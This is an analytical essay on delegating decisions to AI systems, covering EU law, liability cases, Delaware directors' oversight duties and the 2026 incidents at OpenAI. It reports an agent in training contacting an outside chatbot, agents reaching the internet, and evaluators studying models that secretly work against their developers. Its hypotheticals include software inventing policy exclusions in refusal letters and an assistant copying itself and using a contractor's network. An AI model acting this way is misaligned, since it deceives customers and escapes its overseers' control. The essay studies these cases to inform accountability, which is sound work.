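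OpenAI responded much faster in September, when an agent in training made unauthorized contact with an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. An agent can do a great deal in that time, so the company still needed a faster way to stop a problem after noticing it.

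OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards.

These pauses, like Zillow's exit from buying houses, do not show that people could take over the work. If a developer had to continue without agents, its engineers would need to understand the code the agents had written. Anthropic warned in a February 2026 document on one of its models that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

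### Outside checks since the incident

Anthropic promised in September to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of employees. METR had begun an assessment there in August, using internal data, results for unreleased models and staff interviews.

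That assessment also shows the limits of such access. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the public version omits most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on the computing power devoted to safety was dropped midway. The public therefore still depends on Anthropic's own figure that safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development in one week of July.

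In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

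Apollo will place six researchers inside OpenAI to study whether models secretly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed questions, models and periods. Apollo had not announced a start date. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much supporting evidence it includes, so readers may be unable to check some of them. The arrangement also makes Apollo depend on the cooperation of a company it reports on.

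OpenAI said that the agreements would help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that appoints a lenient auditor, or gives its board committee little information, might damage its reputation but would not break any law.

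State laws have more force but so far contain few requirements on delegation. California and New York have both passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish or file safety documents, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September 2026, California also approved SB 813, a law on independent organizations that would verify AI developers' safety. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require developers to admit embedded evaluators or to report how much of their research they have handed to agents. On 16 November, a California state agency recommended making such reporting mandatory.

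California also sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested this claim, but as in the UnitedHealth case, the lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce internal records, including those that show what managers learned in May and who decided to continue the tests.

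## Legal duties of companies that automate decisions

Some laws require a company that automates a decision to involve a person, and liability rules determine who pays if the decision does harm. The European Union has detailed rules on human involvement, and several of the best-known liability cases come from North America.

### The right to human intervention

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions.

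The insurer's refusal to pay for a flooded kitchen very probably falls under Article 22, because it determines what the customer gets under her policy. The insurer would most likely rely on the exception for contracts. Even then, the customer has a right to have a person review her case, to give her side and to contest the refusal. Germany's data protection act lets insurers decide claims entirely by software if the customer gets what she asked for. It makes no such exception for refusals, apart from those involving certain medical fees.

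A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by merely having a person approve each automated decision. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer with twenty seconds per file would be unlikely to meet this standard. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had used automated decisions to block drivers from its app, because the company had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part.

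### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting secret, and maintained that its clients made the decisions.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody could have given the woman a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, but the EU court did not say how much less reliance would be enough.

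Under the ruling, practical influence on a decision matters legally, so the sum a supplier suggests may count as the decision if the insurer's handlers nearly always accept it.

A second ruling, from February 2025, covers what a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

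Such an explanation to the customer with the flooded kitchen might read, "If you had reported the damage within three days, we would have paid your claim." She would learn that her claim was refused because of the delay, not the cause of the leak, and could challenge the refusal on that ground. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

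### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes. An April compromise, explained in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but clarifies the exception for contracts, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

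At present, an insurer's customer can argue that automating the decision on her claim was unnecessary because the insurer still has handlers who could have read it. The insurer would have a better answer if it had dismissed them all, so a strict reading of the exception gives companies a reason to cut the staff who could make these decisions. The April text would remove that reason, but it would also make fully automated decisions easier to justify.

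In June, a draft report in the European Parliament largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and talks can begin once Parliament adopts its own, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The existing Article 22 of the GDPR applies until Parliament and the Council agree.

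### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for both the companies that provide systems it classes as high-risk and the companies that use them. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

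The EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026 that postponed the duties in the original law, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

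The list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not settling claims for burst pipes. The insurer could therefore use software to refuse 20,000 claims a year without being subject to any of these duties, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

Even for a system on the list, it is hard to test whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that reviewers attended a course, that their job descriptions let them overrule the software and that the stop button works, but these checks do not show whether the reviewers notice mistakes.

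The rate at which reviewers overrule a system does not show what share of its errors they catch. Suppose a bank's staff overrule its credit software in 1% of cases. The software might be wrong 1% of the time and the staff catch every mistake, or it might be wrong 10% of the time and the staff catch one mistake in ten. To find out, the bank would have to recheck a sample of decisions independently or plant known errors among the files.

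The AI Act does not prescribe such a test or set the share of errors that reviewers must catch. Technical standards may eventually provide some of this detail. Delays in writing them were one reason for the postponement.

### Paying for what the software did

Few rules outside Europe require a person to make the decision, but a company may still be liable for the result. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) writes that courts have mostly handled such cases by looking at what the organization did, including how it designed and controlled the system and on what terms it delegated decisions, without asking whether the AI system itself did wrong.

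In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

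The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple, does not depend on a theory of what AI is, and would apply to almost any company. A company that uses software to communicate with customers is responsible for the information they receive, just as it would be for a misprint in a brochure.

A warning can affect whether a company is liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI over an allegedly defamatory statement by ChatGPT. Petrin notes that courts have declined to hold developers liable merely for releasing a system they know can make errors, and have considered the developers' warnings and the care they took. A warning would not help the insurer much, because a note at the bottom of a refusal letter that software can make mistakes does not cancel what the insurer owes under the policy.

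### When the supplier is liable too

*Mobley v. Workday* is about whether the company that sells the software can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, and alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

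In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed the central claims in a discrimination lawsuit against Workday to go ahead. US discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the court accepted that the company Workday, not its software, could be an agent if employers had handed it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together.

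In the Workday case, the court did not object to employers letting software screen applicants. By contrast, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing only if the score did not determine the sentence. Petrin reads the Workday ruling as more permissive about delegation as long as the outcomes are lawful, but warns that it rests on discrimination law and may not apply outside it. The Workday court decided only that the case could continue, and in May 2026 Petrin still described the discrimination as an allegation.

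If other courts follow this reasoning, suppliers will find it harder to pass responsibility to their customers. If the tool decides who gets paid, the insurer's supplier could not simply reply that it only provides a tool. But this depends on a law that covers agents, and an ordinary claim for an unpaid insurance benefit is made against the insurer.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect causes harm, the manufacturer must pay compensation even if it was not careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the injured person would have excessive difficulty proving one. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

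The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so neither the insurer's customer nor a rejected job applicant could claim compensation under it. The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove that a company's carelessness with AI had caused harm. The Commission has withdrawn that proposal, as AIhub notes.

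### Rules that require knowledge or intent

Petrin concludes that existing law can cover most harm from AI, because a harmful output usually comes from a system that a company designed, tested, chose or supervised badly, or failed to warn people about. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also argues that AI largely fits traditional liability law.

A company's liability usually derives from a person's. Under the traditional approach in Canada and the UK, a court first asks whether a person did something wrong. If a senior person acting as the company's "directing mind" did, the company is directly liable. If an ordinary employee did, the company may be liable as the employer. If no one did anything wrong, the claim fails unless the law imposes liability without fault.

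Petrin identifies two gaps and expects both to be rare. In the first, everyone took reasonable care, but the system caused a harm nobody could have foreseen. This is close to the responsibility gap Matthias described. In the second, the law punishes an act only if someone had particular knowledge or intent, and nobody did.

Suppose an insurer uses software to write its refusal letters, and managers set it the goal of reducing appeals. The software learns that customers appeal less often if the letter cites an exclusion that is not in their policy. A claims handler who wrote such letters on purpose would be committing fraud. But the managers know nothing about the letters, and the law does not treat the software as having intentions, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove fraud. Customers could still sue for their money, since a breach of contract does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

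Petrin would not call this a true gap if the customers could also sue for negligence, but it still seriously weakens deterrence. The insurer would repay what it owed to the customers who sued and keep the rest, and a manager would be safer never asking how the software had reduced appeals. Managers would stay ignorant only until the complaints reached someone with the power to act.

There are reasons to be less confident than Petrin. He acknowledges that people face considerable obstacles in proving claims about complex, opaque systems. Several of the cases he relies on have produced only early rulings, and one of the most prominent, over a chatbot and a child's suicide, ended in a settlement. The cases also come from people who knew that software had harmed them and could afford to sue, so they leave out customers who believed the letter about their policy.

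*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that courts struggle to divide responsibility for harm caused by AI agents that work over many steps, because the user may not have chosen the harmful course of action and the developer may not have foreseen it. The paper proposes keeping the ordinary rules on defects and warnings when a person uses the agent as a tool. When the person and the agent plan together, it suggests that courts could borrow the control test they apply to independent contractors.

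### Three proposed remedies

Strict liability would make a company pay for harm from its AI systems whether or not anyone was at fault, so injured people would not have to show who had made a mistake or prove how an opaque system works. Petrin objects that AI is not inherently dangerous, unlike storing explosives, for example. He would accept strict liability only for particular uses, because a program that sorts e-mail and one that steers a truck carry very different risks.

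Another proposal is to treat the AI system as the company's agent in law, so that its acts would count as the company's, as an employee's do. Courts now reserve this status for people and legal entities, though they recognize that a company can act through a computer program as its instrument. The change would not solve the problem of the refusal letters, because a prosecutor would still have to show that the software had the state of mind required for fraud. Someone would also have to decide whether inventing exclusions fell within the tasks the insurer had assigned to the software.

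*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes incorporating AI agents. In its example, a household's AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI reports that the network has been using a defense contractor's access point. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can determine which one authorized the connection.

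Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, which would let investigators trace it to the owners. Damages would reduce the money and computing power available to the AI systems in charge. Arbel and colleagues expect this to give those systems a reason to obey the law and to keep out agents with other goals, even if obeying the law is not itself one of the systems' goals.

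The A-corp would address the problem that an AI agent has no money of its own to pay damages. But it might also protect the company that set it up. The insurer could put its claims system into an A-corp with €100,000 and leave customers to sue the A-corp instead. Arbel and colleagues would hold the owners responsible when the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm. This reduces the risk but brings back the dispute over what the owners should have known. Petrin similarly objects that legal personhood for AI could shield people and companies from accountability. He also doubts that it would help claimants much, since courts can already reach assets that an AI system controls.

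He prefers to judge the company as a whole. A court would ask whether the organization met an objective standard of care, even if no single employee fell short. Some US courts already combine what several employees did or knew and attribute the total to the company. This fits the insurer's situation well, because an engineer may know how heavily the system weighs delay while a complaints clerk knows which customers are angry. Combining their knowledge would not help where nobody in the company knew anything relevant. Courts would also have to work out what a careful organization looks like.

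### No general duty to keep people who can take over

In most sectors, no rule requires a company to check whether it could withdraw a system's authority and do the work another way. Financial companies in the EU must plan for leaving a technology supplier, but the plan can be to move to another supplier's software. The AI Act's stop button can halt a high-risk system but does not ensure that anyone is available to do its work.

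Companies can meet the right to human intervention with very few staff. If one in ten of the insurer's 20,000 refused customers asked for a human review, the insurer would have 2,000 cases a year to review. A handler who settles 15 claims a day would need about 133 working days for them, so a single employee could meet these requests. If the software had to be switched off, however, that employee would face 800 new claims a day.

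Liability gives the insurer only a weak reason to keep more handlers. If 36 customers appeal successfully in a year and each receives €5,000, the insurer pays €180,000, whereas ten handlers cost €600,000.

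## Directors' duties and lawsuits over oversight

If wrong refusals lead to fines, lawsuits and lost customers, the insurer's shareholders may ask whether the directors should pay for the loss. Directors owe their duties to the company, so the customer with the flooded kitchen cannot rely on those duties and has to sue the insurer itself. But a shareholder can sue the directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit, and any money the directors have to pay goes to the company.

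The best-known rules come from Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Suppose for now that the insurer is one of them.

### What directors may delegate

Under Delaware's corporation statute, the board either manages the company itself or directs the people who do. The insurer's directors can therefore leave every claim to managers, handlers or software, as long as they keep the power to direct them.

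*Grimes v. Donald* (1996) is the leading case on the limits of delegation. The board of DSC Communications had given its chief executive, James Donald, a contract that let him leave with a large payment if he decided in good faith that the board was unreasonably interfering with his management. A shareholder argued that the directors had given up their authority, because any serious disagreement with Donald could cost the company millions.

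The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that directors may not abdicate their authority, whether formally or in effect, but found that DSC's board had not done so. The directors could still overrule Donald, even if that was expensive. A contract is not an abdication merely because it limits what the board can do later.

This standard is much easier to meet than the reversibility test. The insurer's board could agree to a large exit fee with its software supplier and lay off 50 of the 60 handlers, and a Delaware court would probably still find that it had kept its authority. The directors would probably fail the standard if they had promised to accept the system's decisions whatever happened.

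### The Caremark test

Directors who delegate authority but keep the final say must also make some effort to find out how others use it. In the 1990s, the health care company Caremark paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders sued the directors. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen, the judge in the case, approved a settlement of that lawsuit and wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure it learns of such problems.

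Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) summarizes the test that the Delaware Supreme Court adopted ten years later. Directors may be liable in either of two situations:

- They "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting information to the board.
- They set one up but consciously failed to monitor it.

In both situations, the shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware also lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for it, though not for bad faith. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

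Most of these suits end before trial. A shareholder must normally ask the board to sue first, since the claim belongs to the company. She can skip this step only if she has specific facts suggesting that the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because most of them would probably be liable themselves.

The oversight claim in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) survived a motion to dismiss. In 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products. According to Beresford Booth, the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for managers to report on food safety. The minutes recorded no discussion of the subject, although managers had been receiving positive tests for listeria.

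The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made only one kind of food. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly reported to the board on operations. The court rejected this defense because neither fact showed that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety.

Settling claims is about as central to an insurer's business as making safe ice cream is to Blue Bell's. If the insurer's directors saw monthly figures on speed and savings but never asked how many claims were wrongly refused, a shareholder could make a similar argument.

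### The Boeing ruling of August 2026

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders sued over the board's oversight of safety, and the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim go ahead. The eventual settlement required a $237.5 million payment to the company and several reforms. Boeing set up a board committee on aerospace safety, introduced regular reports to it and promised that at least three directors would have relevant expertise.

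On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them to replace faulty rivets in the fuselage, which was made by a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and the workers closed this one without putting the bolts back, inspecting the work or recording the removal.

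Three public pension funds sued 25 current and former directors and officers, alleging that the board had ignored dozens of red flags about seven problems: inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, debris left in aircraft, repairs and work done out of sequence, poor control of tools and parts, retaliation against employees who raised concerns, and deficient records. The red flags filled 95 pages of the complaint, and most came from reports that the board had received.

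Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The directors had discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Zurn found that none of the reports had put the board on notice of continuing violations of law, or of a serious harm to the company that the directors had a duty to prevent.

Many of the alleged red flags concerned business risks, such as hiring in a difficult labor market, which courts largely leave to directors' discretion. Others were too vague. For instance, reports mentioned letters and notices from the aviation regulator, but the pension funds did not show that directors knew these concerned records of removed parts. Debris in aircraft and poor control of tools were real problems, but the funds had not linked them to the missing bolts.

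The evidence most awkward for the board was about workers who certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2023, managers reported that this problem had remained steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn still found no sign of bad faith, because managers had looked for the causes, trained staff and kept the board informed.

The pension funds also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn pointed out that Boeing had repeatedly postponed its targets when problems arose. She was concerned that the funds were treating thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. If every report counted as a red flag, directors could lower their risk of liability by receiving fewer reports.

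Zurn did not find that Boeing's oversight was good. After the accident, the regulator identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements at Boeing and Spirit. A separate federal suit over Boeing's statements to investors was still pending, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*.

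### Applying the test to AI

Delaware directors can thus be liable for not trying to oversee their company, but seldom for overseeing it badly. Suppose the insurer's board learns that 10% of refusals are wrong. Managers promise to retrain the system, but a year later the figure is still 10%, and the insurer has wrongly refused another 2,000 claims. Under the reasoning in the Boeing case, the directors would probably not be liable if they had discussed the figures and the managers were still working on the problem.

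The distinction between legal and business risk matters even more for a company's ability to reverse a delegation. An insurer that refuses valid claims breaches its contracts and may break insurance law, but letting its claims department shrink until nobody can take the work back is usually lawful, so a court would treat it as a business decision. This changes if the law requires an exit plan, as DORA does for financial companies in the EU.

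Boeing's directors at least received reports about defects. Wrong refusals are so easy to miss that a red flag may never reach the insurer's board, and directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they have not received. The law gives them some reason to set up a reporting system, but little reason to ask whether it would detect wrong refusals.

A Caremark claim over OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would face a similar difficulty. Staff noticed in May 2026 that agents had reached the open internet, but that does not show what the directors knew. Delaware courts have recognized since 2023 that senior officers also owe a duty of oversight, so a shareholder might have a better case against a manager who had been warned.

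All this is a prediction, because no Delaware court appears to have decided a Caremark claim over AI risk as of the end of November 2026. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in May that there had been no such decision. Lawyers at the firm Akerman likewise found no final Delaware decision, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*.

### The suits against Alphabet's and UnitedHealth's directors

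Shareholders have begun to sue directors over AI, but mostly over how companies built it. On 11 November 2026, Phil Rosen, a shareholder of Google's parent company Alphabet, sued 13 of its directors and officers in a federal court in California. They include chief executive Sundar Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rosen accuses the defendants of letting Google train its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*).

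Rosen claims that this breached the directors' duties, unjustly enriched them and made shareholders' voting documents misleading. He also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it bought back $169.6 billion of its shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. He wants damages for Alphabet and better oversight of its compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. No court has tested the allegations, and Alphabet had not responded by late November.

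The reported allegations concern training data and biometrics, not decisions that Alphabet delegated to software. Rosen also accuses the directors of adopting an "unlawful business strategy" rather than failing to notice a problem. Delaware courts recognize this as the most extreme kind of oversight claim, in which directors knowingly break the law for profit. A ruling for Rosen would therefore reveal little about whether directors are liable when they fail to monitor a claims system.

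A shareholder has brought similar claims over training data against Apple's leaders, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. In another 2026 suit, an Oklahoma pension fund accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring repeated violations of privacy law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026).

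The derivative suit against UnitedHealth's directors began in 2024. A Swedish asset manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund amended it in August 2026. Tozzi and Voreacos (2026) report in *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* that the investors accuse the board of ignoring risks for years. The investors say UnitedHealth neglected cybersecurity at Change Healthcare, a company it had bought, which later suffered the largest US healthcare data breach on record. They also say UnitedHealth shut down an internal audit that had revealed problems in its Medicare billing. UnitedHealth declined to comment.

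The patients' claims about nH Predict are in a separate class action, and the reports on the directors' suit focus on security and billing. The audit allegation still matters for companies that automate decisions. If directors knew that managers were closing an audit because of its findings, this would be stronger evidence of a conscious failure to monitor than anything in the Boeing complaint. Closing the audit for that reason would be like the insurer no longer sampling refusals after the first sample looked bad.

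Potter (2026), in *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*, describes another allegation, also unproven, that UnitedHealth rushed to integrate Change Healthcare to make the purchase irreversible. If this is true, the company deliberately gave up its ability to undo the purchase rather than losing it through neglect.

### Boards that use AI for their own decisions

A board can also use AI to help make its own decisions. A bank's directors might use a model to predict how customers would react if the bank closed half its branches. Few directors could explain how the model had produced the prediction, and some legal scholars argue that relying on such a "black box" amounts to abdication.

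Langenbucher (2025) disagrees in *Ownership and Trust*, arguing that directors must "own" their decisions but can do so while using a system nobody can explain. They abdicate if they commit to following its recommendation no matter what. Otherwise, the prediction is only one element in a decision that rests on many uncertain assumptions.

Her example is a pharmaceutical company deciding whether to pay for research based on results from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. The directors need to know how reliable the results are, whether the company can test them and what testing would cost, but not how AlphaFold found a structure. They can then weigh the possible profit against the cost of being wrong, as they would with a human researcher's idea.

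This reasoning does not work for a decision on whether to obey the law. Suppose a bank installs an opaque model that grants or refuses loans. Its programmers have programmed it to ignore sex and religion, but it may infer them from first names or from what people do on Saturdays. Langenbucher argues that directors are not allowed to estimate the chance of illegal discrimination and accept it as a business risk.

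She combines the two ideas, ownership and trust, in a matrix showing how closely courts would examine a board's decision. A board has less ownership of a decision the more it relies on others' help. Trust is how much discretion the law gives directors on the subject.

| | Little reliance on help (high ownership) | Heavy reliance on help (low ownership) |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment (high trust) | Lightest scrutiny: investing in research after seeing AlphaFold's results | Medium scrutiny: a business decision that rests mainly on an AI prediction |
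| Legal compliance (low trust) | Medium scrutiny: an explainable credit model that uses a short list of known data | Strictest scrutiny: an opaque model that decides on loans automatically |

Langenbucher's matrix places each use of AI along the scale according to how much of the decision the AI accounts for, so directors need not settle whether AI is more like a pocket calculator or an outside expert. Delaware's statute, by contrast, has different rules for different human advisers. Directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees, but they must choose an outside expert with reasonable care and reasonably believe that the expert is competent.

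One board decision can also fall into several categories. When the insurer's directors approved the claims system, they made a business judgment that it might lower costs. Whether the system would refuse claims that the law requires the insurer to pay was a compliance question, so on this view the directors should have looked into that question more closely.

The idea of ownership is the weak point because, as Langenbucher concedes, the line between preparing a decision and making it will often look artificial. A board that debates every AI forecast for an hour and then always follows it has formally kept its authority, but its debates may not affect the result.

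Strict scrutiny also does not necessarily lead to liability. In the Boeing case, Zurn presumed that directors act in good faith even when they respond to reports of serious legal risks. The matrix may therefore be a better guide to where directors should take care than to when a Delaware court would hold them liable.

### Proposals for a duty of AI care

Opponents of the existing approach want directors to have a new duty of care specifically for AI. It might require them to understand what a system is allowed to decide, have it independently tested and know who can stop it. The best argument for it is that a rule that makes liability depend on bad faith suits problems that produce warnings, but an automated system can harm thousands of people without warning. Directors who could be liable for failing to look for problems would have a reason to order the tests.

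Directors already owe a general duty of care, which covers decisions about AI. Most Delaware companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and a new duty specific to AI would change little there if companies could do the same for breaches of it. If they could not, boards might reject useful systems or pay consultants for reassuring reports. The duty would also need limits, because a spam filter and a system that refuses claims both count as AI. Basing it on the harm a decision can do, whatever technology is used, would probably work better.

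Directors might even breach their duties by failing to use AI. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without properly examining its value. If a cheap and reliable tool could have revealed a problem in minutes, a future court might likewise find directors grossly negligent for not using it.

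In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an older precedent from outside company law, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court rejected the excuse that most other tugs had none either.

Most AI predictions are still less dependable than storm warnings, and directors have wide discretion over which tools to buy. A court is therefore unlikely to fault the insurer's board any time soon for keeping human claims handlers. It might more plausibly expect the board to use software that searches past refusals for patterns, since this helps people find errors without giving the software authority over any claim.

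### The contrast with German law

On paper, German law is stricter with directors. They are liable for ordinary negligence, and the company's articles cannot excuse them. German law protects their business judgments only if they prove that they gathered appropriate information, whereas in Delaware the shareholder must prove that they did not. Langenbucher describes a 2011 ruling in which Germany's highest civil court refused to excuse directors who had relied on a lawyer's illegal plan for raising capital, because they should have checked whether the advice was plausible. In 2013, a Munich court ordered a former finance director of Siemens to pay €15 million because the company's system for preventing bribery had been inadequate, although he later settled for much less. If the insurer were German, its directors could therefore be liable for a reporting system they honestly believed was good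 enough. But the supervisory board, which appoints the managing directors, usually decides whether to sue them, and it may be reluctant to expose its own failure to supervise.

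## What boards check, and how they could check it

Delaware courts seldom hold directors liable for poor oversight, so oversight depends largely on what boards choose to examine. Outsiders can learn something about those choices from companies' published documents and surveys of directors.

### What companies disclose

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined whether the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge the risks of AI. They studied the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for passages on AI. A language model compared each passage with a list of 24 AI risks, and a person then checked the result for every company and every risk.

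One of the 24 risks is "loss of human agency", which includes people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Only four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, although 96 of them deploy AI. All four were in the information sector (software, media and telecommunications). None of the 39 banks, insurers and other financial companies in the sample mentioned it. No company in the random group did either, so the estimated share of the largest 1,000 companies that acknowledge it is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 3.1%. Among the largest 100, 41% acknowledged discrimination, and 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all.

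Deciding whether a passage acknowledges a risk takes judgment, and the human coders agreed with one another only moderately. Saeri and colleagues e-mailed the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because they were not listed. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had withdrawn 45 planned job cuts the year before, provided funding for the research and reviewed its design. The researchers report that the bank did not influence the analysis.

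A published policy is weak evidence that a company controls its systems well, and a company that publishes nothing may still do so. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks. But they so rarely gave enough detail to show which risk a measure addressed that the researchers abandoned their plan to match measures to risks.

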